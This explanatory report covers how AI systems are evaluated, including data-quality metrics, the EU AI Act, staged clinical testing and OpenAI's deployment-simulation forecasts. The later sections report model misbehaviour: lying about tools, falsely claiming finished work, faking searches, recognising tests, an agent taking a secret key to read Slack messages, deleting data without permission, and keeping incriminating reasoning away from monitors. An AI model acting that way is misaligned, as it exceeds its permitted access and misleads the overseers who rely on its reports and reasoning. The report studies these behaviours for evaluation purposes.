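One dataset holds simulated readings from 100 aircraft engines as they wear out. It scored 100% on completeness and accuracy, but a simulator is unlikely to lose data. The accuracy test checked only whether one engine's temperatures stayed close to their own average, so a sensor that always read ten degrees too high would have passed.

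The other dataset contains 32,561 records from the 1994 US census, which researchers use to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Its coverage score was 100% because the formula divides the number of categories present by the number expected, and all five racial categories appear at least once. A dataset with one Black person and 32,000 white people could also score 100%. The score also did not reflect that only 10,771 of the records, or 33%, are of women.

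A separate metric, "representation bias", flagged a difference between the sexes, but it compares incomes rather than representation. It divides the share of women with high incomes (10.9%) by the same share for men (30.6%), giving 0.36, and a value below 0.8 triggers a warning. Doubling the number of women in the dataset would leave this ratio unchanged if the new records had the same mix of incomes. The gap may also accurately reflect what people earned in 1994. It would still matter to a bank using the data for lending decisions, but not because of poor coverage.

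*18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) describes an open-source tool, built by the group behind the report, that scores any dataset on the 18 metrics. But no tool can calculate coverage from the dataset alone, because someone has to supply the target population. ETSI similarly concludes that quality depends on intended use and that many metrics need outside information. To check coverage, a vetter would do better to compare each group's share of the data with its share in the intended setting than to count categories.

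### Article 10 of the EU's AI Act

EU law requires the data for high-risk AI systems, including those that triage emergency patients, to cover the people and conditions of use. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" in view of the intended purpose. The data must have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the system is meant to be used. It must also reflect the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of the intended use, as far as the purpose requires. Providers must identify gaps in the data and work out how to address them.

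China's rules set numerical pass marks for a corpus but don't require it to suit a particular setting. Article 10 does require this, which would give a regulator grounds to object to the triage assistant's city data, but it doesn't specify how many patients over 80 would be enough. Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists data quality among the subjects on which standards are still being developed. One draft, described in StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, would cover bias in any data used to build or assess a system. ETSI's report is not binding, though ETSI intends it as the basis for a later specification.

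The EU postponed these duties partly because the standards were delayed. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Cobalt, the amendment moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

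The postponement also exempts more systems. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies the rules to a system already on the market by the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A company that sold its triage assistant to private clinics in November 2027 and did not significantly change its design might never have to meet Article 10.

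The Omnibus does make it easier to measure error rates by ethnicity or disability. Testers need personal data on these traits to do so, and EU privacy law restricts its use. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only when no other data would do and under strict safeguards, including deletion afterwards. The amended version extends this permission to deployers and to makers of other AI systems and models. Providers that lack the skills to check their data can also hire outside firms to verify it, according to a recital of the Act quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

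### Whether broad pretraining makes the checks unnecessary

Many products now run on a general-purpose model trained on a large part of the public web. One could argue that such broad data will cover the intended users and uses without special effort. Even 0.07% of a 15-trillion-token corpus is more than 10 billion tokens, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. A model can also apply what it learns in one language or dialect to another.

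The argument is reasonable for groups that write a lot online, but much weaker for Javanese in a corpus like mC4. Kreutzer and colleagues compared a translation model's performance in 21 languages with the data available for each. Performance correlated with the amount of data (0.66) and its quality (0.44), and most strongly with the product of the two (0.73), which approximates the number of good sentences. The model evidently hadn't made up for missing text by learning from other languages. This is a correlation in a small sample. The model is also several years old, and today's models may transfer more between languages.

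Collecting more data also doesn't correct a biased filter. A developer who collected ten times as many pages and applied C4's word list would probably still lose about 42% of the pages in African American English. Dodge and colleagues predict that models trained on such data will perform poorly on text from and about minorities, but they didn't test this. Some conditions of use barely appear on the web. Nurses don't publish their triage notes, for example, so a model trained on every public page could still misinterpret one hospital's abbreviations.

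A company that builds on somebody else's model can rarely measure what is in the training corpus. *What Carries Forward?* audited 41 model releases and found that only two disclosed the mix of languages well enough to meet its criterion, and only three did so for the mix of subject areas. The 14 most open releases all fell short on languages, although anyone with access to their data could measure the mix directly.

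Broad pretraining therefore makes counts of each group in the data less useful, since they are hard to get and a low share may do no harm. It doesn't remove the need to measure error rates by group. The seaside hospital could test the assistant on 500 of its own patients over 80 without access to the pretraining corpus, and the company could still count ages in the much smaller set of records it used for fine-tuning.

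## Testing a tool in its setting before release

A benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) can show that the triage assistant is accurate for patients over 80, but not that it will help a nurse on a busy night. The nurse has to type in the right symptoms, wait for the answer and decide whether to believe it. Blood-pressure readings may arrive late, or come from a machine the developer never saw.

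Testers can find such problems by testing in stages that move closer to real use. They can run the tool on another hospital's records, then ask people to use it on invented cases, then run it on current patients while hiding its output from staff. Finally, they can let staff act on the output while somebody checks it. The later tests are slower and riskier for patients, so it makes sense to start with the earlier ones.

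### Another hospital's records

External validation means running a finished tool on records from a place that supplied none of its training data. The records already exist and include what happened to each patient, so the test costs little and puts nobody at risk. It can reveal that a tool has learned patterns specific to the hospitals that supplied its training data, which a benchmark built from the same hospitals would not show.

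The best-known case is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from Epic, whose software holds the patient records of many US hospitals. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Epic's documentation reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. This measure is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

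At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays. Of these, 843 involved sepsis, for a precision of 12% and a recall of 33%. Most of the sepsis patients it flagged had already received timely antibiotics, so an alert could have helped only the other 183.

Epic revised the model in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' records before using it. The new version also no longer used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the old model could predict sepsis from the doctor's suspicion. A later Michigan study found that the original model performed close to chance when given only data from before doctors ordered a blood culture.

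Any of those hospitals could have run the Michigan test on its own records before turning on the alert. But such external validation uses records from a time when nobody acted on the tool's output. The pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk could have passed at any hospital that gave asthmatics intensive care.

### People using the tool on invented cases

In a user trial, some people try to complete a realistic task with the tool, and a control group tries without it. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford led such a trial of medical chatbots, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios of someone falling ill, drawn from ten for which doctors had agreed on the answers. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers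 randomly assigned them to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who used whatever they normally would, often a search engine.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and worse at naming conditions.

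The transcripts help explain the gap. Participants often left out symptoms that the models needed. The models usually mentioned a relevant condition at some point, but alongside wrong ones, and participants didn't reliably pick the right one. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

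Bean and colleagues had a second language model play the patient, which could save a developer money. The simulated patients did better than the real ones, and both they and exam questions were poor predictors of where real people would fail.

The participants weren't ill, and a frightened person might describe symptoms either more or less carefully. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may produce better questions, so the percentages are probably out of date. The design is still useful because it has a control group. Without one, a company could advertise that its users choose the right action 44% of the time and never learn that those users would do as well with a search engine.

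### Live patients and hidden results

In a silent trial, the tool runs on live cases in its real setting, but nobody acts on its output. The testers later compare its predictions with what happened. Live data, unlike old records, comes with delays, missing fields and the current mix of patients.

In 2022, Jethro Kwong and colleagues described a silent trial at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. Their model predicted from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney had an obstruction. Its area under the curve fell from about 0.90 in development to about 0.50 in the trial, which is no better than guessing. The team traced the problem to differences between the new cases and the training data, adjusted the model, and recovered most of the loss. If doctors had been relying on the model, some children might have missed surgery or had an operation they didn't need before anyone discovered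 the problem.

Silent trials can take a long time when the important cases are rare. Suppose the triage assistant's hospital sees 200 emergency patients a day and 0.5% of them, or one a day, have had a stroke. By the rule of three, the assistant would have to catch about 300 strokes in a row before the hospital could be confident that it misses fewer than 1% of them, so the trial would last about ten months. The hospital also has to decide beforehand what to do if the assistant flags what looks like an emergency that the nurse has missed. Telling the nurse would mean the trial was no longer silent for that patient, but withholding the warning would be hard to justify.

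### Nurses acting on the results

A silent trial can't show how staff respond to a tool. Google learned this in Thailand with a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, which can cause blindness. In earlier tests on stored images, the program was about as accurate as specialists. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google then observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics, in a study published in 2020. Nurses there had been sending photographs to specialists and waiting up to ten weeks for a reply, while the program could answer in minutes.

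The program rejected 21% of the 1,838 photographs that nurses submitted in the first six months as too poor to read. Its designers had set a high standard for images to prevent wrong answers, but many clinics had no properly dark room for taking them. Patients whose photographs failed had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if their eyes were healthy, and could lose a day's work. Slow internet connections caused queues. Some nurses began to discourage patients from taking part because they expected unnecessary referrals. A silent trial would have recorded the rejected photographs, but not the patients whom nurses talked out of screening.

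The project continued, with changes to how clinics handled unreadable images. In 2022, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported on the tool's use with more than 7,000 patients in Thailand's national screening programme. It caught 91% of sight-threatening cases, against 85% for the specialists who also read the images, and raised about as many false alarms. In 2024 Google licensed it to partners in Thailand and India. The accuracy measured on stored images therefore held up fairly well, and most of the early problems came from the rooms, the internet connections and the rules for referral.

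### Loosening human review in steps

In a staged release, a person approves everything the tool does at first, then checks less as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with AI that prescribes drugs. A state office waives some licensing rules for a company for a limited time, and the company agrees to safeguards and reporting.

The first pilot, by a company called Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. It covers 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). That article says physicians will review the AI's output for the first 250 patients. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead describes the rule as the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by random checks of about 10%. If the drugs fell into 20 classes, the second rule would require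 5,000 initial checks.

The second pilot, approved in October 2026, lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and from then on checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

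By the rule of three, a tool that makes no serious errors with its first 100 acne patients could still have a true serious error rate of about 3%, or 0.6% after 500 patients. That may be acceptable for skin creams, but it is weaker support for renewing heart or psychiatric drugs. If one renewal in 1,000 would do serious harm, a run of 250 would include no harmful ones 78% of the time.

Physicians can also miss errors. A physician who has approved 99 good prescriptions in a row may only glance at the hundredth. Physicians also can't see a symptom that the patient never mentioned to the AI. To measure how carefully physicians check, the companies could plant wrong prescriptions in the review queue.

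Doctronic was still under full review about three months after launch. A status update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents. Physicians and the AI sometimes disagreed, but Doctronic rated none of these cases as worse than a "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, which the office thinks are unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because most outcome measurements were due in later phases. Doctronic analyzed the disagreements itself, so independent clinicians should probably rate a sample of them before the review loosens.

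John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. This objection applies mainly to the later stages, since a clinician authorises every request at first. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook" and urges caution even though refills may seem a modest step. Under Utah's 12-month contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the waiver is not an endorsement. Patients who suffer physical harm can still sue under any law the contract doesn't waive.

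### Replaying past conversations through a new model

The developer of a general chatbot has no single setting, such as a hospital ward, in which to run a silent trial, but it has records of how people used its previous model. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which replays those conversations through a new model before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested it on the company's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

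The researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations and remove information that identifies the users. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. For example, if someone asked GPT-5.2 three questions about a tax form, the researchers might keep the first two questions and GPT-5.2's answers, then have GPT-5.4 answer the third.

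An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before. For known kinds, another model grades every reply, and the developer uses the share it flags to predict the rate after release. If it flags 18 replies in 100,000 for hateful content, the developer predicts the same rate in real use. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

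Unlike OpenAI's usual safety tests, this approach measures behaviour on the mix of inputs a tool receives in real use. The "challenging prompts" in OpenAI's tests are also real conversations, but the company picked them because earlier models had misbehaved in them.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. A hospital that bought a triage assistant built on GPT-5.4 would therefore learn little from these forecasts about what its nurses ask the assistant.

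### How accurate the forecasts were

For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 behaviours. Eleven concerned harmful content or conversations, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine included inventing facts and claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. They registered their forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before they first looked at the outcomes. The outcomes couldn't have influenced the final forecasts, but OpenAI didn't have them when it decided to release the model.

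Across three releases, two of which the researchers studied only in hindsight, the rate of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where every model scored zero and the test couldn't predict any change. Without extremist content, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10, a much smaller advantage.

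A developer also can't know before release which rates will change a lot, so it is more useful to ask how often the simulation was right when it predicted a large change. By a rough count from the paper's figures for prohibited content, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10. That is still a good record, though the sample is small.

Predicting the exact rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

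| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Inventing facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation predicted that "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have done a search, would almost disappear. The behavior instead became three times as common, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

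Simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 would have worked about as well overall as the simulation. This assumption was further off for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly better. The researchers had registered the opposite prediction and report that it failed. The simple method benefited because many rates barely changed between the two models. But it can never predict a change, and a developer deciding on a release most needs to be warned of changes.

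The simulation gave better estimates than the challenging prompts for six of nine kinds of prohibited content. The count was eight before the researchers corrected a mistake that had weakened the estimates from the prompts. They made the correction after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat this result as confirmed.

To find where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced its real rates. The gaps between the simulated and real rates accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Differences between the old and new conversations mattered less, and on their own would have caused an error of at most about 2.5 times. This is encouraging, since a developer can fix its simulation but can't control what users ask. The researchers say they have since fixed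 what they suspect was the main cause, a difference between the software that ran the simulation and the software that serves real users.

OpenAI now uses the method for releases. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on that model, forecast a 40% rise in prohibited sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. The company judged the rate low enough and released the model. OpenAI also reports that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation had since changed too much. A developer could avoid this by keeping a working copy of the old simulation until it has scored the forecasts.

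### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own conversations and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and 99 to 100% of those from ordinary tests, including public exams and OpenAI's private ones, as tests. For the ordinary tests, its reasoning mentioned obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests were often from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

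The researchers also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote while answering. They found mentions of a possible alignment test in 27% of runs on a set of tests for scheming, but in only 0.02% of real conversations and 0.01% of simulated ones.

The advantage was smaller for a newer model working as a coding agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports signs of test awareness in 9.6% of Astra's simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tasks. The rate in the original traffic, which came from several models, was 0.76%. Unexpected events may be one cause. According to a reply to a forum post about *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models tend to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed since they last looked. Such events also happen in real use, so some suspicion is normal, but a simulator's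 mistakes would add to it.

### Simulated tools for agents

Agents are harder to replay than chats because they act on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests to other computers hundreds of times in one task. By the time of the replay, those files have changed, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

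OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model simulate the tools. If the agent asks to open a file, the second model supplies what the file would probably have contained. To make its answers realistic, the researchers gave it the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some network services. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. Another model then compared real and simulated runs and tried to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is about what guessing would give.

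The simulation predicted more serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw an increase of similar size when its staff began using the model. This is good evidence for the method, even though the company didn't publish a precise comparison.

OpenAI tested Astra by replaying 54,218 coding tasks. A monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one flagged run, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The gap between the models is too large to be chance, and it was slightly larger among tasks where neither model showed signs of suspecting a test.

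However, the monitor detects misbehaviour partly from the model's written reasoning, and the same report says that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Many serious actions, such as deleting data, are visible without the reasoning, so missed misbehaviour probably doesn't explain the whole difference. OpenAI could check by having people review a sample of unflagged runs from both models.

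### A version that outsiders can repeat

Because only OpenAI has access to ChatGPT's private conversations, its researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users received free access to older ChatGPT models in exchange for sharing their chats. The researchers replayed about 100,000 of these conversations through each new model and compared the results with real rates from ChatGPT.

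Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were also right 64% of the time about which of two models showed less of a given misbehaviour, compared with 50% for guessing. That is surprisingly good for conversations that are two or three years old and often very short, with about 3% containing only a greeting.

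The averages hide much larger errors for behaviours connected with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, separated out six such behaviours and found errors about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat's users had mostly asked a chatbot questions, so the data contains few situations in which a model could lie about using a tool.

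Outsiders also rarely see a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. Accuracy fell much more for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without knowing how certain the model was.

They then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. For the 11 models that also appeared in a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for provoking misbehaviour, the two rankings agreed almost perfectly. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday conversations might reveal something about how a model would behave when the stakes are high, or that Petri's scores might mostly reflect ordinary faults such as making things up. They don't know which explanation is correct, and they warn that an OpenAI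 judge may favour OpenAI's models.

An independent tester could use the same public data on any model, but would need access from the developer to do so before release. Without private traffic to check their forecasts against, they would also have to rely on OpenAI's estimate of the likely error.

### What a replay misses

If a new chatbot can book flights and its predecessor couldn't, the old records will contain few requests to book one, and those will come from users who didn't expect it to work. The forecasts stayed reasonably accurate across the GPT-5 series, whose models were fairly similar. Williams and colleagues say this is not evidence that the forecasts would remain accurate after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

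Rare harms are also easy to miss. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI says the practical limit of its experiments is a failure rate of about one in 200,000 messages. The researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. For example, if all the failures occur in medical conversations, which make up 1% of the total, a million medical conversations would contain about ten failures, or one in 100,000. Multiplying by 1% gives the overall rate of one in 10 million. But this works only if the developer knows which kinds of conversation are risky. For severe harms, the developer still needs people who deliberately try to provoke them.

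The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has only one known success. It would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release, but the researchers established this in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, neither they nor a later audit of real conversations found anything new. The researchers conclude that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. This assumes that the audit notices anything that appears at least ten times, and one success is little support for that assumption. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures will inevitably appear only in real use, and describes a way to find them afterwards from how users respond.

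Users also adapt to a model. The replay ends after one reply, so it can't show whether a user would believe a false answer, argue with it or come to depend on the model over several months. OpenAI tried simulating further turns and found no meaningful improvement in its estimates, possibly because it was estimating how often the model misbehaves, not how it affects users afterwards. The Oxford trial suggests that simulated users would be a poor guide to those effects, so a developer who wants to measure them would need to test with real people.

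A company releasing its first product has no conversations to replay. It could begin with public data, but the makers of the triage assistant would find very few conversations with nurses in WildChat. They would do better to test the assistant with nurses on invented cases and then run a silent trial in one hospital. With the hospital's permission, they could keep the requests from that trial and replay them whenever they changed the assistant or the developer updated the underlying model.

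## What outsiders can learn and verify about training data

Suppose a novelist suspects that a developer trained its chatbot on one of her books. She could read the developer's public summary of its training data. If the developer agreed, an auditor could also search the data for passages from the book. Even if the search found nothing, she might want proof that the auditor had searched the data actually used for training, because the developer could show the auditor a version without her book and train on another.

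California and the EU now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Outsiders can still search private data only if the developer cooperates, and researchers have demonstrated practical proofs about training data only for models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Summaries required by law

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, even for free, to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. The requirement covers systems released since January 2022, according to Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). A company that substantially modifies somebody else's model, for example by fine-tuning it, must also post a summary.

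The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics that the law requires developers to address. These include the datasets' sources or owners, their size, their collection dates, and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material. Developers must also state whether they bought or licensed the data, how and why they cleaned it, and whether they used synthetic data.

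*California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (Crowell & Moring, 2025) points out that the law doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the state would probably enforce the law through its general unfair competition law.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training data. Under the European Commission's 2025 template, developers name large public datasets and list the top 10% of web domains they scraped, by amount of content taken. Small companies can list fewer domains. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces the summary requirement partly to academics who wanted something like the nutrition labels on food.

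Companies' first summaries under the California law are vague. OpenAI lists public internet data, licensed data, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives a starting date of around 2018. xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, also lists broad categories of data. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, notes that copyright holders can't tell from OpenAI's summary whether the company used their work. The novelist would learn much more from the name of one public dataset, such as Books3, because she could look for her book in it.

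### Measuring disclosure

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on what they disclose. According to Orr, its December 2025 edition found that the composition of training data was among the subjects developers disclosed least about.

*What Carries Forward?*, the October 2026 audit in which DeepSeek's scores fell over time, applied 24 of the index's criteria to 41 releases from 17 model families. Releases that offered little beyond the model's parameters averaged 5.2 out of 24, while those that also offered substantial access to training code and data averaged 16.1. Of the 41 releases, 37 disclosed the size of the training data, but none fully met the criterion on overlap between training data and test questions, so outsiders could not use the documents alone to rule out such overlap.

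Newer models often come with less information. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases in the same model family, the score fell 11 times and rose 6 times. A score can also rise when a developer hasn't restored information it stopped publishing. Meta listed the data sources for its first Llama model and the proportion it drew from each, but gave no equivalent list for Llama 2 or Llama 3.1. The score still rose from 6 for Llama 2 to 8 for Llama 3.1, mainly because Meta described its data processing in more detail.

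The audit covers only models that outsiders can download, so it provides no evidence about closed ones. A lower score also doesn't mean that a company withdrew anything, because the auditors gave credit for older documents only when the developer had confirmed that they still applied.

### What summaries leave out

Orr argues that even a detailed list of a dataset's contents would not make developers accountable, because it would not explain how and why they chose the data. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own web crawlers, but outsiders don't know how these crawlers find pages or which they collect first. Such choices can favour older, well-linked English pages from institutions. Orr adds that documentation written afterwards tends to make improvised decisions look more orderly than they were.

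C4's word filter supports this argument. A summary could accurately describe the filter as removing pages with offensive words, and a reader would probably approve without learning how much African American English it removed. AB 2013 requires developers to give the purpose of any cleaning, which covers some of the "why", but a one-line answer would meet that requirement without revealing the problem. An audit trail written at the time would be more useful.

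Developers reply that disclosure gives away trade secrets. In a motion quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI called California's AB 2013 a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said it gives competitors a roadmap. The company sued California in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its property, compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague.

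In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as commercial information, reasoning that a customer might want to know whether a model had trained on medical data before relying on it. But he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. One of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry a broad ruling for xAI could undermine other transparency laws.

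Trade secrecy is a weak argument against publishing summaries like those companies have posted, since a rival gains little from learning that xAI uses public internet data. It would be a stronger argument against publishing sources and their proportions, as Meta did for the first Llama, but that is also the information a researcher would most want.

Developers have other reasons to be vague. Naming a source can invite a lawsuit, and Orr thinks copyright cases have encouraged secrecy. Some developers may not know the answers. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013* (2025) argues that a company using other people's datasets or models may be practically unable to check them for licences or personal information. This is plausible, since many licence labels are missing or wrong, but it is a better reason to keep provenance records than to abandon disclosure.

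Lawsuits can force a company to disclose more about its training data, though the disclosure may still be incomplete. In a copyright case against it, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used for training. The judge said the idea that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The judge could not check the list without better access to the data.

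### Searching data without seeing it

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, and EleutherAI tested a way for outsiders to search a private dataset without reading it. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes the process:

1. The evaluator receives mock data, which has the same structure as the real data but none of its private contents.
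2. The evaluator writes a program to answer their question and tests it on the mock data.
3. They submit the program to the developer, who can approve it or ask for changes.
4. The approved program runs on the real data, which stays on the developer's computers.
5. The developer inspects the results and releases them to the evaluator.

In the demonstration, EleutherAI acted as the developer. It hosted more than 200,000 documents, mostly ordinary web text, with some sensitive biology documents from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The evaluator searched for three fairly harmless organisms as stand-ins for dangerous ones: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus, and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which usually causes mild illness in adults.

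The program used a standard search method called TF-IDF. It gives a document a high score for a word that appears often in that document but rarely in the others, so "influenza" counts for much more than "the".

| Search term | Documents returned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 0.01% | 79% | 79% |
| RSV | 0.03% | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 0.03% | 21% | 57% |

The search worked best for "subtilis", probably because writers have few other names for it. "RSV" also abbreviates a Bible translation, which may explain some of its false alarms. Many of the documents the search missed were about products and laboratory chemicals. Judging from the figures, only a few dozen documents concerned any of the three organisms, so the percentages are rough.

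OpenMined argues that perfect retrieval was unnecessary because the evaluator only needed to know whether the data contained the organisms. That is reasonable for a yes-or-no question, but a regulator checking whether a filter had removed nearly all the text on a pathogen could not rely on a search that misses 40% of it. The evaluator could calculate recall here only because the team already knew which documents were relevant. In a real audit, the evaluator would have to measure recall beforehand on other data or ask the developer to plant test documents.

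The arrangement gives the developer a lot of control. EleutherAI had no reason to hide anything, but a less cooperative developer could reject an awkward question, or read it and delete the relevant documents before running the program. OpenMined acknowledges that evaluators still need assurance that their program ran as written and on the promised data.

### Signs of training data in a model's behaviour

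An outsider with no access to the data can look for signs of it in the model, a method called membership inference. Models tend to predict text from their training data better than similar text they have never seen. A common measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × Σ log p)

Here L is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Low perplexity is only weak evidence that the model was trained on the text, because a novel full of clichés is easy to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on it.

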